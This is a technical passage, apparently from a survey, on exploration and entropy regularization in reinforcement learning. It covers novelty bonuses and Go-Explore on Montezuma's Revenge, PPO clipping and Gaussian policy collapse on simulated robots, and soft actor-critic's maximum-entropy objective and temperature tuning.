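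This may also be why DQN does better. An untrained DQN tends to repeat whichever action its network happens to score highest, and if that action is up, the chicken crosses. Such luck could also explain why Dueling Double DQN fails, though none of these papers tests the explanation.

Bellemare and colleagues class Kangaroo and Enduro as easy to explore, meaning that occasional random actions are enough to find a high-scoring policy. A3C also scored some points on Kangaroo, so it had rewards to learn from. That makes premature convergence a more plausible explanation on Kangaroo than on Freeway, but it is still a guess.

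As in the four-room grid, a stuck agent and one that never met a reward can both score zero, so we can't tell them apart from the final score. We would also need a record of how often rewards appeared in the training data and how the policy's entropy changed. Neither Mnih and colleagues nor Schulman and colleagues report these figures for the three games.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps, and the first reward is a key worth 100 points. Bellemare and colleagues' A3C agent averaged 0.06 points after 200 million frames, or about one key in every 1,700 games. The agent had found the reward, but far too rarely to learn from it.

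### Why random actions rarely add up to a plan

An Atari joystick allows 18 actions: nine positions, each with or without the button. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct actions in a row, and only one action is correct at each step. The chance that random play succeeds is

(1/18)^20 ≈ 7.8 × 10^−26

or about one in 1.3 × 10^25. At a million attempts per second, the expected wait is about 400 billion years.

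An entropy bonus can't improve these odds, because uniformly random play already has the maximum entropy, 2.89 nats per step. To complete the sequence half the time, the agent has to choose the correct action 96.6% of the time at every step, which limits its entropy to about 0.25 nats. The bonus can keep the policy from ruling out alternatives at each step, but it doesn't coordinate actions across steps, which a long purposeful sequence requires.

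Real games are easier to explore, because many different sequences of actions lead to the same place. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part. They estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps.

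A random player would therefore collect about 100 rewards over 200 million frames, with each action held for four frames. Because random play finds some rewards, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues that the early failures on this game were not necessarily failures of exploration. But A3C updates after every five actions, so only about one update in 100,000 would contain a reward.

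The discount factor also makes learning harder. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart even for an excellent player. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value, compared with 74% at γ = 0.999. Schulman and colleagues' PPO agent scored 42 points after 40 million frames at γ = 0.99. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent reached 2,497 points with γ = 0.999 and about two billion frames, without any special exploration method. More data and a longer horizon helped considerably, but the score was still well below the human average of 4,753.

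### Rewarding new places instead of random actions

Exploration can also be directed: the agent receives an extra reward for reaching states it has rarely seen. Bellemare and colleagues added such a bonus to A3C. Since Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, they could not simply count visits. Instead, they trained a model to assign each screen a probability, and inferred a count from how much that probability rose after one more sighting. If it was ρ before and ρ′ after, the inferred count is

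N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A rise from 1% to 1.98% implies the agent has seen the screen about once before, while a rise from 1% to 1.0099% implies about 100 times. The bonus is 0.01/√(N + 0.01), where N is this estimated number of earlier visits, so it is 0.1 for a new screen, about 0.01 after one visit and about 0.001 after 100.

Unlike A3C's entropy term, this bonus is part of the reward, so it counts toward the return. An action that leads to a new room several steps later gets some of the credit, so the agent can learn a whole route to unfamiliar territory. The bonus also shrinks as the territory becomes familiar, which an entropy bonus does not.

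After 200 million frames, adding the count bonus raised A3C's score from 0 to 27.3 on Freeway, from 47 to 5,476 on Kangaroo and from 0 to 749 on Enduro. These gains could have come from fixing either kind of failure, because a reward for new states can both supply a missing signal and draw an agent away from a policy it has settled on. The bonus also lowered the score on H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077, and across all 60 games plain A3C had the best score about as often as the version with the bonus.

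On Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare and colleagues had more success when they gave a DQN agent a count bonus. Within 50 million frames, the agent explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with two without the bonus. A3C with the count bonus averaged 142.5 points when training treated each lost life as the end of a game, and 1,127 when it did not. Burda and colleagues suggest why such details matter: if all future reward stops at "game over", an agent rewarded for novelty becomes too cautious to attempt a risky jump into an unknown room.

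Random network distillation measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent sees, and its prediction error is the bonus. The error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones. Adding this bonus to PPO raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152.

Predicting a fixed network's output avoids a problem that affects some curiosity-driven agents. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because random delays in the controls made the exact moment of crossing unpredictable, and it scored only 400.

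Random network distillation still struggled with plans that require giving up immediate rewards. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The last two doors block the exit, so the agent has to forgo the rewards for opening two easier doors and save those keys. It rarely did so, because the novelty reward for saving keys was too small.

Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for differing from its own recent policies. An agent that always goes right can earn this reward by switching consistently to going down, but not by adding a little noise in every cell. They tested this on large grids with a reward of 1 in the far corner and many distracting rewards of 0.001 in the middle. On a 100×100 grid, ordinary DQN averaged 0.010 and the new method 0.604. The grid experiments did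 not include an agent with an entropy bonus, so they show an advantage over DQN's random actions, not over entropy regularization.

### Returning first, then exploring

A novelty bonus can lead an agent to a promising area without ensuring that it can get back there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can fail. In detachment, the agent forgets how to reach an area it had not finished exploring. In derailment, the random actions meant to help it explore knock it off course on the way. If an agent takes a wrong action 1% of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes a 500-step route less than 1% of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the agent more likely to reach the area but less likely to explore once it arrives.

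Go-Explore separates returning to a place from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, explores with random actions and adds anything new to the archive. This exploration is no more sophisticated than an untrained A3C agent's, but it works because each short burst of random play starts far into the game.

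This search produces sequences of actions rather than a policy that can handle unexpected events, so a second stage trains a policy on the best sequences. The final policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same test conditions. Grouping states by room, position, level and keys instead of by how the screen looked raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

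Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, even though it used the same grouping of states as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. Go-Explore's main limitation is that restoring a saved state requires a simulator, although the researchers also built a version that learns to return to saved states by itself.

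Go-Explore's second stage adapts a method like that of Salimans and Chen, who started training near the end of a recorded human game. Each time their PPO agent could match the human score from the starting point at least 20% of the time, they moved that point slightly earlier, until the agent could play from the beginning. With this method, training time grows roughly as N² instead of exponentially when a reward requires N exact actions. Their agent scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the recording.

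Even with exploration this easy, the entropy weight needed careful tuning. When the policy was too random, the agent made too many mistakes to match the recorded score over a full game. When it was too deterministic, the agent stopped trying alternatives and learning stalled. Salimans and Chen found a workable balance for Montezuma's Revenge, but on Gravitar and Pitfall they found no settings that let training work all the way back to the start of the game.

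## PPO on simulated robots: when the entropy bonus makes little difference

Schulman and colleagues treated the entropy bonus as optional when they introduced PPO. They gave it a weight of 0.01 on Atari games but left it out of their main robot benchmark, a set of seven simulated tasks such as making a one-legged machine hop forwards. In later, much larger experiments on similar robots, the bonus rarely helped, even though agents trained on these robots do get stuck on poor strategies.

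### What clipping limits

PPO uses each batch of data many times. On the robot benchmark it collected 2,048 steps and went through them ten times in groups of 64, so it took 320 gradient steps before collecting anything new. By the later steps, the policy differs from the one that produced the data. PPO measures the difference with a ratio for each sampled action,

ratio = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

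and maximises the average of

L_clip = min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the advantage, and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If an action did better than average, raising its probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If it did worse, lowering its probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum, the gradient still pushes a probability back when an update has moved it the wrong way.

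The full objective adds two terms:

L_clip − c₁ · (V(s) − V_target)² + τ · H(π(s))

The first addition trains the value estimate, and the second is the same entropy bonus as in A3C. On the robots, Schulman and colleagues dropped the bonus and trained the value estimate in a separate network, so clipping was the only restraint on the policy. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. When they replaced clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy, the best version scored 0.74.

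Because the limit is a ratio, it affects rare and common actions very differently. The table compares it with a limit of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, the target that worked best in the KL version. The calculation assumes that the probabilities of all other actions change by the same factor.

| | Rare action | Common action |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 1% | 90% |
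| Probability at which clipping removes the incentive | 1.2% | never |
| Highest probability within 0.01 nats | 3.1% | 93.7% |

An action with a probability of 90% would have to rise to 108% to reach the upper limit, so clipping never restrains its rise. If it rises to 99% in one round, its ratio is only 1.1, but the combined probability of the other actions falls from 10% to 1%. An action that starts at 1% needs about 22 rounds at the maximum rate to reach 50%, even if the agent samples it in every round. Some methods for training language models raise the upper limit for this reason.

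Clipping also does less to keep the policy close to its predecessor than its name suggests. An action that the agent did not sample has no term in the objective, so nothing stops its probability from falling. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping also does not limit the size of a single gradient step. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step moves a good action's ratio far past 1.2, the action's gradient becomes zero and nothing pulls the ratio back. A KL penalty would pull it back, because it keeps growing as the policy moves further from its predecessor.

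### How a Gaussian policy stops exploring

A robot's action is a list of real numbers, one for each joint. The usual policy draws each number from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose mean μ comes from a neural network. Its standard deviation σ sets how far the actions spread around the mean, and it alone determines the entropy:

H = log σ + 1.42

At σ = 1 the entropy is 1.42 nats per joint, and each halving of σ lowers it by 0.69 nats. Unlike the entropy of a softmax policy, it has no lower limit and becomes negative when σ drops below about 0.24.

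In most implementations the agent learns σ along with everything else. The policy gradient on log σ from one sampled action is

A · ((a − μ)²/σ² − 1)

A better-than-average action within one standard deviation of the mean therefore narrows the curve, and one farther out widens it. Once the mean reaches a peak in the reward, nearby actions do better than distant ones, so σ shrinks even if there is a higher peak elsewhere.

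As a Gaussian policy narrows, the probability of sampling actions far from its mean falls very quickly. Suppose the mean has settled at 0 and a better region lies below −2. At σ = 1, about 2.3% of samples land there. At σ = 0.5, about one in 32,000 do, and at σ = 0.25, about one in 1.6 quadrillion, so a benchmark run of one million steps will almost certainly include none.

The entropy bonus pushes log σ upwards with a constant force equal to its weight, τ. This is an advantage over the softmax case, where the push fades as the policy approaches certainty. But the usual weights are small. Take a one-step problem with reward −(a − m)², where m is the best action. With the policy's mean at m, the bonus and the reward balance at σ = √(τ/2), which is 0.07 for τ = 0.01. The bonus stops the policy from narrowing further, but by then the policy is already far too narrow to find another peak. Holding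 σ at 0.5 would take a weight of 0.5.

Researchers can also set σ themselves instead of having the algorithm learn it. For harder tasks, in which a simulated humanoid had to run, steer and get up off the ground, Schulman and colleagues lowered log σ on a fixed schedule from −0.7 to −1.6, which takes σ from about 0.50 to 0.20. This prevented the policy from becoming nearly deterministic early in training, whatever rewards it received.

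A small σ can also destabilise training. A sample two standard deviations from the mean contributes 2/σ to the gradient with respect to the mean, so its contribution is ten times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1, even though the distribution is a tenth as wide. Hsu and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem with a reward peak near −0.9 and only noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. Under PPO, the policy moved to the peak and σ shrank quickly. After about ten rounds the policy drifted into the noise, and σ was then too small for it to find the peak again.

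### A half-cheetah on its back

HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes an agent that learned to move forwards while lying on its back. The agent used Normalized Advantage Function rather than PPO, but any agent that learns from its own behaviour could get stuck the same way.

Irpan's best guess is that the habit began with random movements, some of which made the robot fall forwards. Falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, so the robot began to do it every time. It then learned that one strong push produced a backflip and a little more reward. Once it was backflipping consistently, it always ended up on its back. It could then learn either to right itself and run normally or to shuffle along on its back, and the second was probably easier.

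Reward was plentiful here. Each new habit earned more than the last and made the ordinary way of running harder to reach. It is unclear whether an entropy bonus would have helped. Getting up takes several coordinated movements that may earn nothing until the robot is running, and extra noise in each joint rarely produces such a sequence, just as random joystick movements rarely reach a distant key.

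Irpan's second example is a two-segment arm that should reach for a target. In one run, its initial network happened to output extreme forces, so the arm started spinning at high speed. To learn anything else, it would have had to take several exploratory actions in a row that slowed it down, and it never did.

Hsu and colleagues show the influence of the starting policy in a cleaner setting. They placed a worse reward peak at +1 and a better one at −2, and started PPO with a Gaussian policy with mean 0 and σ = 1. About 24% of the first samples fall within 0.5 of the worse peak, compared with 6% for the better one. PPO settled on the worse peak, but it found the better one when they replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed interval and can start out almost uniform.

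Their other example uses a softmax policy with 100 actions. One action has an average reward of 1, and the rest are split about evenly between rewards of 0 and about 0.5. PPO with clipping got stuck on the 0.5 actions in about half the runs. When a batch doesn't include the best action, clipping still lets the probability of each 0.5 action grow by 20%, which makes the next batch more likely to miss the best action too.

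Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of runs stuck, while replacing clipping with a KL penalty led to success in all 20 runs. But the policy still had to sample the best action. With 1,000 actions, the KL penalty succeeded in only about 30% of runs, compared with under 10% for clipping.

### What 250,000 agents showed

The largest test of the entropy bonus is in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* by Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020). They listed more than 50 choices required to implement an algorithm like PPO, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

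Because varying every choice at random would have produced mostly broken agents, the researchers started from a good PPO configuration and varied one group of related choices at a time, always together with the learning rate. They trained each configuration three times and averaged each run's score over all of training, so runs that learned faster scored higher. They used the median of the three averages as the configuration's score. They compared two values of a choice by the 95th percentile of scores among configurations with each value, which is roughly the score of the best of 20 random attempts at tuning the other choices.

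To study regularization, they sampled 4,000 configurations per robot and trained 60,000 agents in all. Some configurations had an entropy term, and others had a KL term that kept the policy close to its previous version or to a fixed Gaussian with σ = 1. Each term was either a penalty with a fixed weight or a constraint, where the program adjusts the weight automatically to keep, for example, the entropy above a chosen threshold.

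Andrychowicz and colleagues found no evidence that any of these regularizers helped significantly on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah all the constraints helped, the entropy constraint most of all. The choice of threshold hardly mattered, so they attribute the gain to the high weight that each constraint has before the automatic adjustment lowers it. That weight starts at 1, over 300 times the largest fixed entropy weight in the study. Constraints that only kept the policy close to its previous version helped too, so the benefit may have come from smaller early updates rather than from more randomness. The result therefore doesn't clearly support using a strong entropy bonus that fades quickly.

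The starting policy had a much larger effect. The researchers tried initial values of σ from 0.1 to 2, for actions that the simulator limits to between −1 and 1. Performance was very sensitive to this choice, and 0.5 was best on every robot except Hopper, which did better with a higher value. Shrinking the weights in the policy network's last layer, so that the first actions centre on zero in every situation, raised the score on Humanoid by 66% on its own.

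Starting with σ = 0.5 makes the robots' initial actions less random than the common default of σ = 1. At σ = 1, about 32% of the samples for each joint fall outside the allowed range and become full force in one direction or the other, compared with about 5% at σ = 0.5. Less initial randomness may therefore have given these robots more useful experience.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested a minimum value for σ, the most direct way to keep the curve from becoming too narrow. They tried minimums of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and concluded that the choice matters little as long as the minimum is not too high. If narrowing curves had been limiting the performance of the best agents on these robots, a minimum should have made a clear difference.

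They offer two explanations for the weak results. PPO's clipping already keeps updates small, which may make the KL terms redundant, and careful initialization may already provide enough exploration without the entropy term. The second explanation is plausible, but they varied the initial σ and the entropy weight in separate experiments, so they did not test it directly. Serfilippi, Franceschelli, Corradi and Musolesi (2025), discussed below, cite another study of continuous control, *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu and colleagues, 2021), to support the point that entropy does not always help.

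### Would these experiments have caught a stuck agent?

The study measured how well a tuned agent usually does, but an entropy bonus might be more useful for preventing occasional bad runs. Because each score is the median of three runs, a single run in which the half-cheetah ends up on its back would barely affect it. Taking the 95th percentile of these scores then leaves out most of the poor configurations. The researchers also kept the policy random during evaluation, so an agent that had explored more would have lost points for its noisier movements even if it had learned a better gait.

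The study also tested a limited range of fixed entropy weights, from 0.00001 to 0.003, all below the 0.01 PPO used on Atari. Only about 270 of the 4,000 configurations per robot used a fixed entropy bonus, spread over six weights and five learning rates. The study is good evidence that a small bonus adds little to a well-tuned PPO agent on these robots, but weaker evidence about large bonuses or badly tuned agents.

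Hsu and colleagues argue more broadly that the benchmarks themselves hide the problem. They plotted reward against action at the start of several standard robot tasks and found mostly smooth landscapes with a single peak. The tasks also have sensible limits on the actions, and many PPO implementations use one σ for all states, which keeps it from shrinking quickly. Under these conditions, a policy can mostly follow the slope uphill, with little need to search for a distant alternative.

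I think this objection is largely right, but a plot of the first action cannot show a trap that forms over many steps. HalfCheetah rewards every bit of forward movement, yet Irpan's agent still got trapped. Sparser rewards would not necessarily make the bonus more useful. In a published experiment that Irpan cites, about a quarter of the runs with a sparser HalfCheetah reward earned almost nothing. An agent that never finds a reward needs a better search method rather than more noise. The bonus can help most between these extremes, where rewards are common but misleading and a few random actions can still reach a better option.

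The results for individual robots are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues found that randomness helped on Hopper and Walker2d and made little difference on HalfCheetah, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found the reverse. Their tests differed, however, because Ahmed and colleagues held σ fixed, while Andrychowicz and colleagues let the agent learn it from a reasonable starting value. A policy fixed at σ = 0.1 has much more to gain from extra entropy than one that starts at σ = 1 and narrows as it learns. Whether entropy helps therefore depends on the training setup as well as the robot.

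### Alternatives to the plain bonus

Recent work has tried to make the bonus less dependent on its weight. Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization*, multiply the entropy by the policy's squared distance from uniform choice. With N actions, the new bonus is

C = H(π) · Σ_a (π(a) − 1/N)²

Like entropy, it is zero for a deterministic policy, but unlike entropy, it is also zero for a uniform one. With two actions, it is highest when the split is about 88/12, so it pushes a 99/1 policy towards more randomness and a 60/40 policy towards less.

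They compared this version with ordinary PPO on six tasks, using five weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and five runs of each. The plain entropy bonus had little effect on two simple control tasks, though high weights slowed learning slightly. Large weights badly hurt performance on CoinRun, a platform game, and stalled learning on Crafter, a survival game. On the Atari games Asteroids and Riverraid, a well-chosen weight improved the score, but a weight that was too small had no effect and one that was too large hurt performance. The new bonus matched or beat a well-tuned entropy bonus on those two games over a much wider range of weights, and did not hurt performance on CoinRun.

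Serfilippi and colleagues also built a task with adjustable difficulty. It extends the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart to several carts joined by springs and dampers, and the agent can push only one cart at a time. With fewer than nine carts, PPO solved the task with or without an entropy bonus. From nine to eleven carts, PPO without the bonus fell further behind as carts were added, and the bonus clearly helped with ten or eleven. Because the type of task stayed the same, this is some of the better evidence that an entropy bonus is more useful on harder tasks. However, adding carts also adds available actions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having more actions.

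The main benefit of the new bonus is that it needs less tuning. Many of the comparisons average over all the weights, including ones that nobody would choose for an entropy bonus after a few trial runs. The formula also does not depend on the rewards, so when a nearly uniform policy gives a worse action slightly more probability, the bonus increases that probability further. And it applies only to finite lists of actions, so it cannot yet be used for a robot with a Gaussian policy.

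For robots, Ma (2022), in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, made entropy part of the return, as a maximum-entropy objective does, by adding the entropy of the next state to the reward for each action:

r(s_t, a_t) + γτ · H(π(s_{t+1}))

An action now gets more reward if it leads to a state where the policy has high entropy, and the advantage estimates carry that credit back to earlier actions. Over five runs per task, this version outperformed standard PPO on all the simulated robots that Ma tested, including HalfCheetah. A large τ hurt performance because it outweighed the task reward. A small constant τ worked well, but decaying it generally worked better.

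Adding entropy to the reward can steer an agent towards particular states only if σ varies between states and the value estimate includes future entropy. Many PPO implementations use one σ for every state, so every next state has the same entropy and the extra reward can influence only how long an episode lasts.

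## Soft actor-critic: entropy as part of the goal

Ma's version of PPO added the entropy of the next state to the reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is built around the same idea. The agent learns to predict how much reward and entropy will follow each action, and also trains on stored experience that PPO would discard. SAC learns robot control considerably faster than PPO, but later experiments suggest that planning for future entropy contributes little to this advantage.

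### Counting future entropy

In symbols, the maximum-entropy objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · (r(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t))) ]

To plan for this total, the agent needs two predictions. The soft Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return it expects after taking action a in state s, including the entropy of all later states. The soft value, V(s), also includes the entropy of the choice in s itself:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s))

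V(s) is therefore the policy's average Q-value plus τ times its entropy. The best policy under this objective is the softmax of Q/τ, as on a bandit but with soft Q-values in place of rewards. For that policy the formula simplifies to

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

When one action is far better than the rest, the state's soft value is almost exactly that action's Q-value. When K actions are equally good and the rest are far worse, the soft value is higher than their shared Q-value by about τ log K. A state is therefore worth more if it offers several good actions.

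The soft Bellman backup connects each state to the next. It replaces the current estimate of Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state s′:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Repeating this backup carries information about entropy back to earlier decisions.

### A choice between two rooms

Suppose an agent first chooses between two rooms and then takes one of eight actions in the room it enters. In the narrow room, one action earns 1.0 and the other seven earn nothing. In the wide room, all eight earn 0.9. With τ = 0.1 and no discounting, the two kinds of entropy regularization lead to opposite preferences:

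| | Narrow room | Wide room |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward after entering | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Soft value | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Chance of entering, entropy bonus | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of entering, maximum-entropy objective | 25% | 75% |

Both agents behave identically inside the rooms, because no later states remain to plan for, but they differ at the first choice. With an entropy bonus, the agent keeps that choice somewhat random but compares the rooms by reward alone. The maximum-entropy objective adds τ log 8, or 0.208, to the wide room's value for the entropy available there. The maximum-entropy agent would still favour the wide room if the actions there earned only 0.8.

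Because of this preference, the maximum-entropy agent earns less reward on average (0.925) than the agent with the bonus (0.973), but it spends more time where a mistaken or disturbed action does little harm. On tasks that require precision, the same preference can lead it to the wrong behaviour.

### From predicting drivers to controlling robots

Researchers first used this mathematics to explain behaviour rather than produce it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) uses a probability distribution over routes to model how people drive and navigate, because real drivers are noisy and imperfect. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived a version of the soft backup for settings where the outcome of each action is uncertain. They pointed out that replacing the soft maximum with an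 ordinary maximum turns the procedure into value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended the idea to neural networks and continuous actions with an algorithm called soft Q-learning. It estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy directly. The agent must draw actions from a distribution proportional to exp(Q/τ), which is hard when an action is a list of real numbers and the distribution can have any shape. Soft Q-learning therefore trains a second network to produce approximate samples, and the quality of those samples limits how well the method works.

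Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, avoided this difficulty by estimating the Q-values of the policy the agent already has and then improving that policy. In each state, the improvement step looks for

π_new = argmin over π′ of KL( π′ ‖ exp(Q_old/τ) / Z )

where Z scales the target so that its probabilities add up to 1. If the policy can take any form, the new policy is exactly the target. A robot's policy is usually Gaussian, so SAC looks for the Gaussian closest to the target and squeezes its samples into the allowed range.

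With exact Q-values, this step never makes the policy worse under the maximum-entropy objective. The old policy is one of the candidates, so the new one must be at least as close to the target. Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as using the old one throughout. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that using the new policy throughout is also at least as good. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating evaluation and improvement converges to the best policy of the allowed form if the set of actions is finite and the agent evaluates each policy exactly. The practical algorithm has no such guarantee, because a robot's actions are usually continuous and neural networks only approximate the Q-values.

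If two very different actions are both good, the target has two peaks, but SAC's Gaussian policy has only one. Minimising the KL divergence in this direction usually places the Gaussian over one of the target's peaks. SAC can therefore still converge prematurely on one of the actions, even though its objective rewards keeping both.

### Learning from old data

SAC stores the latest million transitions (each a state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer. It can reuse them without importance weights because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. To estimate the value of the next state, SAC samples a new action from the current policy and uses that action's predicted Q-value.

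Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, in the follow-up *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), describe a loop with five parts:

1. Take an action sampled from the policy and store the transition.
2. Draw 256 transitions from the buffer and move the Q-network's predictions towards r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)), where a′ is the fresh action.
3. Change the policy to reduce the average of τ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), using stored states and fresh actions.
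4. Adjust the temperature.
5. Move a slowly changing copy of the Q-network, which supplies the predictions in the second step, 0.5% of the way towards the current one.

With one round of updates for every new transition, SAC uses each transition about 256 times on average, compared with ten times in PPO's robot benchmark. This reuse also helps SAC learn from rare actions. An on-policy learner that happens to try a good action can learn from it only in that batch, while SAC can keep learning from it for a million steps, even if the policy has stopped choosing it. But the buffer can't provide actions the agent never tried.

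Training the policy on predicted values creates another problem, because some predictions will be too high by chance and the policy will move towards the actions they overrate. SAC therefore trains two Q-networks, or critics, independently and uses the lower of their predictions. Haarnoja and colleagues took this technique from TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. They found that SAC with a single critic could learn to control even a humanoid, but that using two made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

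### A temperature that adjusts itself

In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the maximum-entropy objective, this has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature τ by ten. In the two-room example, the chance of entering the wide room would fall from 75% to about 0.04%. A temperature that works for one robot may therefore be useless for another. It can also stop working for the same robot during training, because the rewards grow as the policy improves.

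Haarnoja and colleagues' follow-up replaces the fixed temperature with a target for entropy. The agent maximises reward alone, subject to the constraint

E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H̄

where H̄ is the lowest acceptable average entropy. The standard method for such problems attaches an adjustable price to the constraint, and here that price is τ. After each update, SAC changes it by

τ ← τ − λ · (H(π) − H̄)

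where H(π) is the policy's current average entropy and λ is a learning rate. If the target is −6 nats and the entropy has dropped to −8, τ rises by 2λ and randomness becomes more valuable. If the entropy is −4, τ falls by 2λ. The theory behind this update assumes a convexity that neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that it worked in practice.

The entropy constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Using the same fixed σ in every state would not allow this.

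The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah's six joints. Each action lies between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats per joint. The target of −1 per joint allows fairly precise movements, since it corresponds to a uniform choice over about 18% of that range, or to a bell curve with σ ≈ 0.09. Most of SAC's extra randomness therefore comes early in training, before τ has fallen from its high starting value.

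Someone still has to choose the entropy target, and a bad policy can meet it as easily as a good one. Some users also set a minimum temperature. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater robot to follow a pipeline, uses a target of −1.8 and keeps the temperature τ at or above 0.018.

### Simulated benchmarks and two real robots

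Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with PPO, TD3, soft Q-learning and DDPG, an older algorithm with a deterministic policy, on simulated robots. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and tested it every 1,000 steps. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones, in both learning speed and final score. DDPG made no progress on Ant or either of two humanoids. The self-adjusting temperature worked on every task, so the researchers did not need to tune τ for each robot.

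The five SAC runs also gave similar results, but this is only weak evidence that SAC runs rarely get stuck. Even if each run had a one-in-five chance of getting stuck, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

The team then trained two physical robots without any simulation. Minitaur is a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Its reward favoured forward speed and penalised jerky movements and certain postures that led to falls. It learned to walk on flat ground in 160,000 time steps, or about two hours. People reset it when it fell or wandered off. The trained policy also walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and went down steps, though training had included none of these.

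The second robot was a three-fingered hand with nine joints that had to turn a valve to a set position. SAC learned the task in three hours when it was given the valve's angle directly. An earlier study reported 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task. SAC took 300,000 steps, or 20 hours, when it had only camera images.

These results show that SAC works well, but they don't show that entropy is the reason. SAC differs from PPO in its data reuse and critics as well as its objective, and the PPO time on the valve comes from a separate study. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy for Minitaur's ability to handle new terrain, but they didn't train a Minitaur without it. Soft Q-learning also maximises entropy and reuses data, and in these tests it had twin critics too. It learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final scores, so those three features alone don't account for SAC's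 performance.

### Removing the entropy reward

SAC uses entropy in the policy update, where it keeps the current choice from becoming too certain, and in the Q-values, where it acts as a reward for reaching states where later choices will be random. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated these two uses with a variant called SACLite, which keeps entropy in the policy update but removes it from the Q-values. In effect, SACLite is SAC with an ordinary entropy bonus. A second variant, SACZero, keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average so that it averages zero.

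The first experiment used a chain of five positions. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the far end. An agent that acts at random has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, so with temperature τ = 0.2 it receives an entropy reward of 0.14 per step. Wandering therefore gives a net reward of 0.09 per step, which stops when the agent reaches the end. With a fixed temperature, SAC hardly ever reached the end. With a learned temperature, it eventually succeeded every time but took longer than the two variants.

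Adding entropy to the reward can change how long the agent tries to make an episode last, an effect Yu and colleagues call reward inflation. The agent receives the entropy bonus only until the episode ends, so positive entropy gives it a reason to prolong the episode. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

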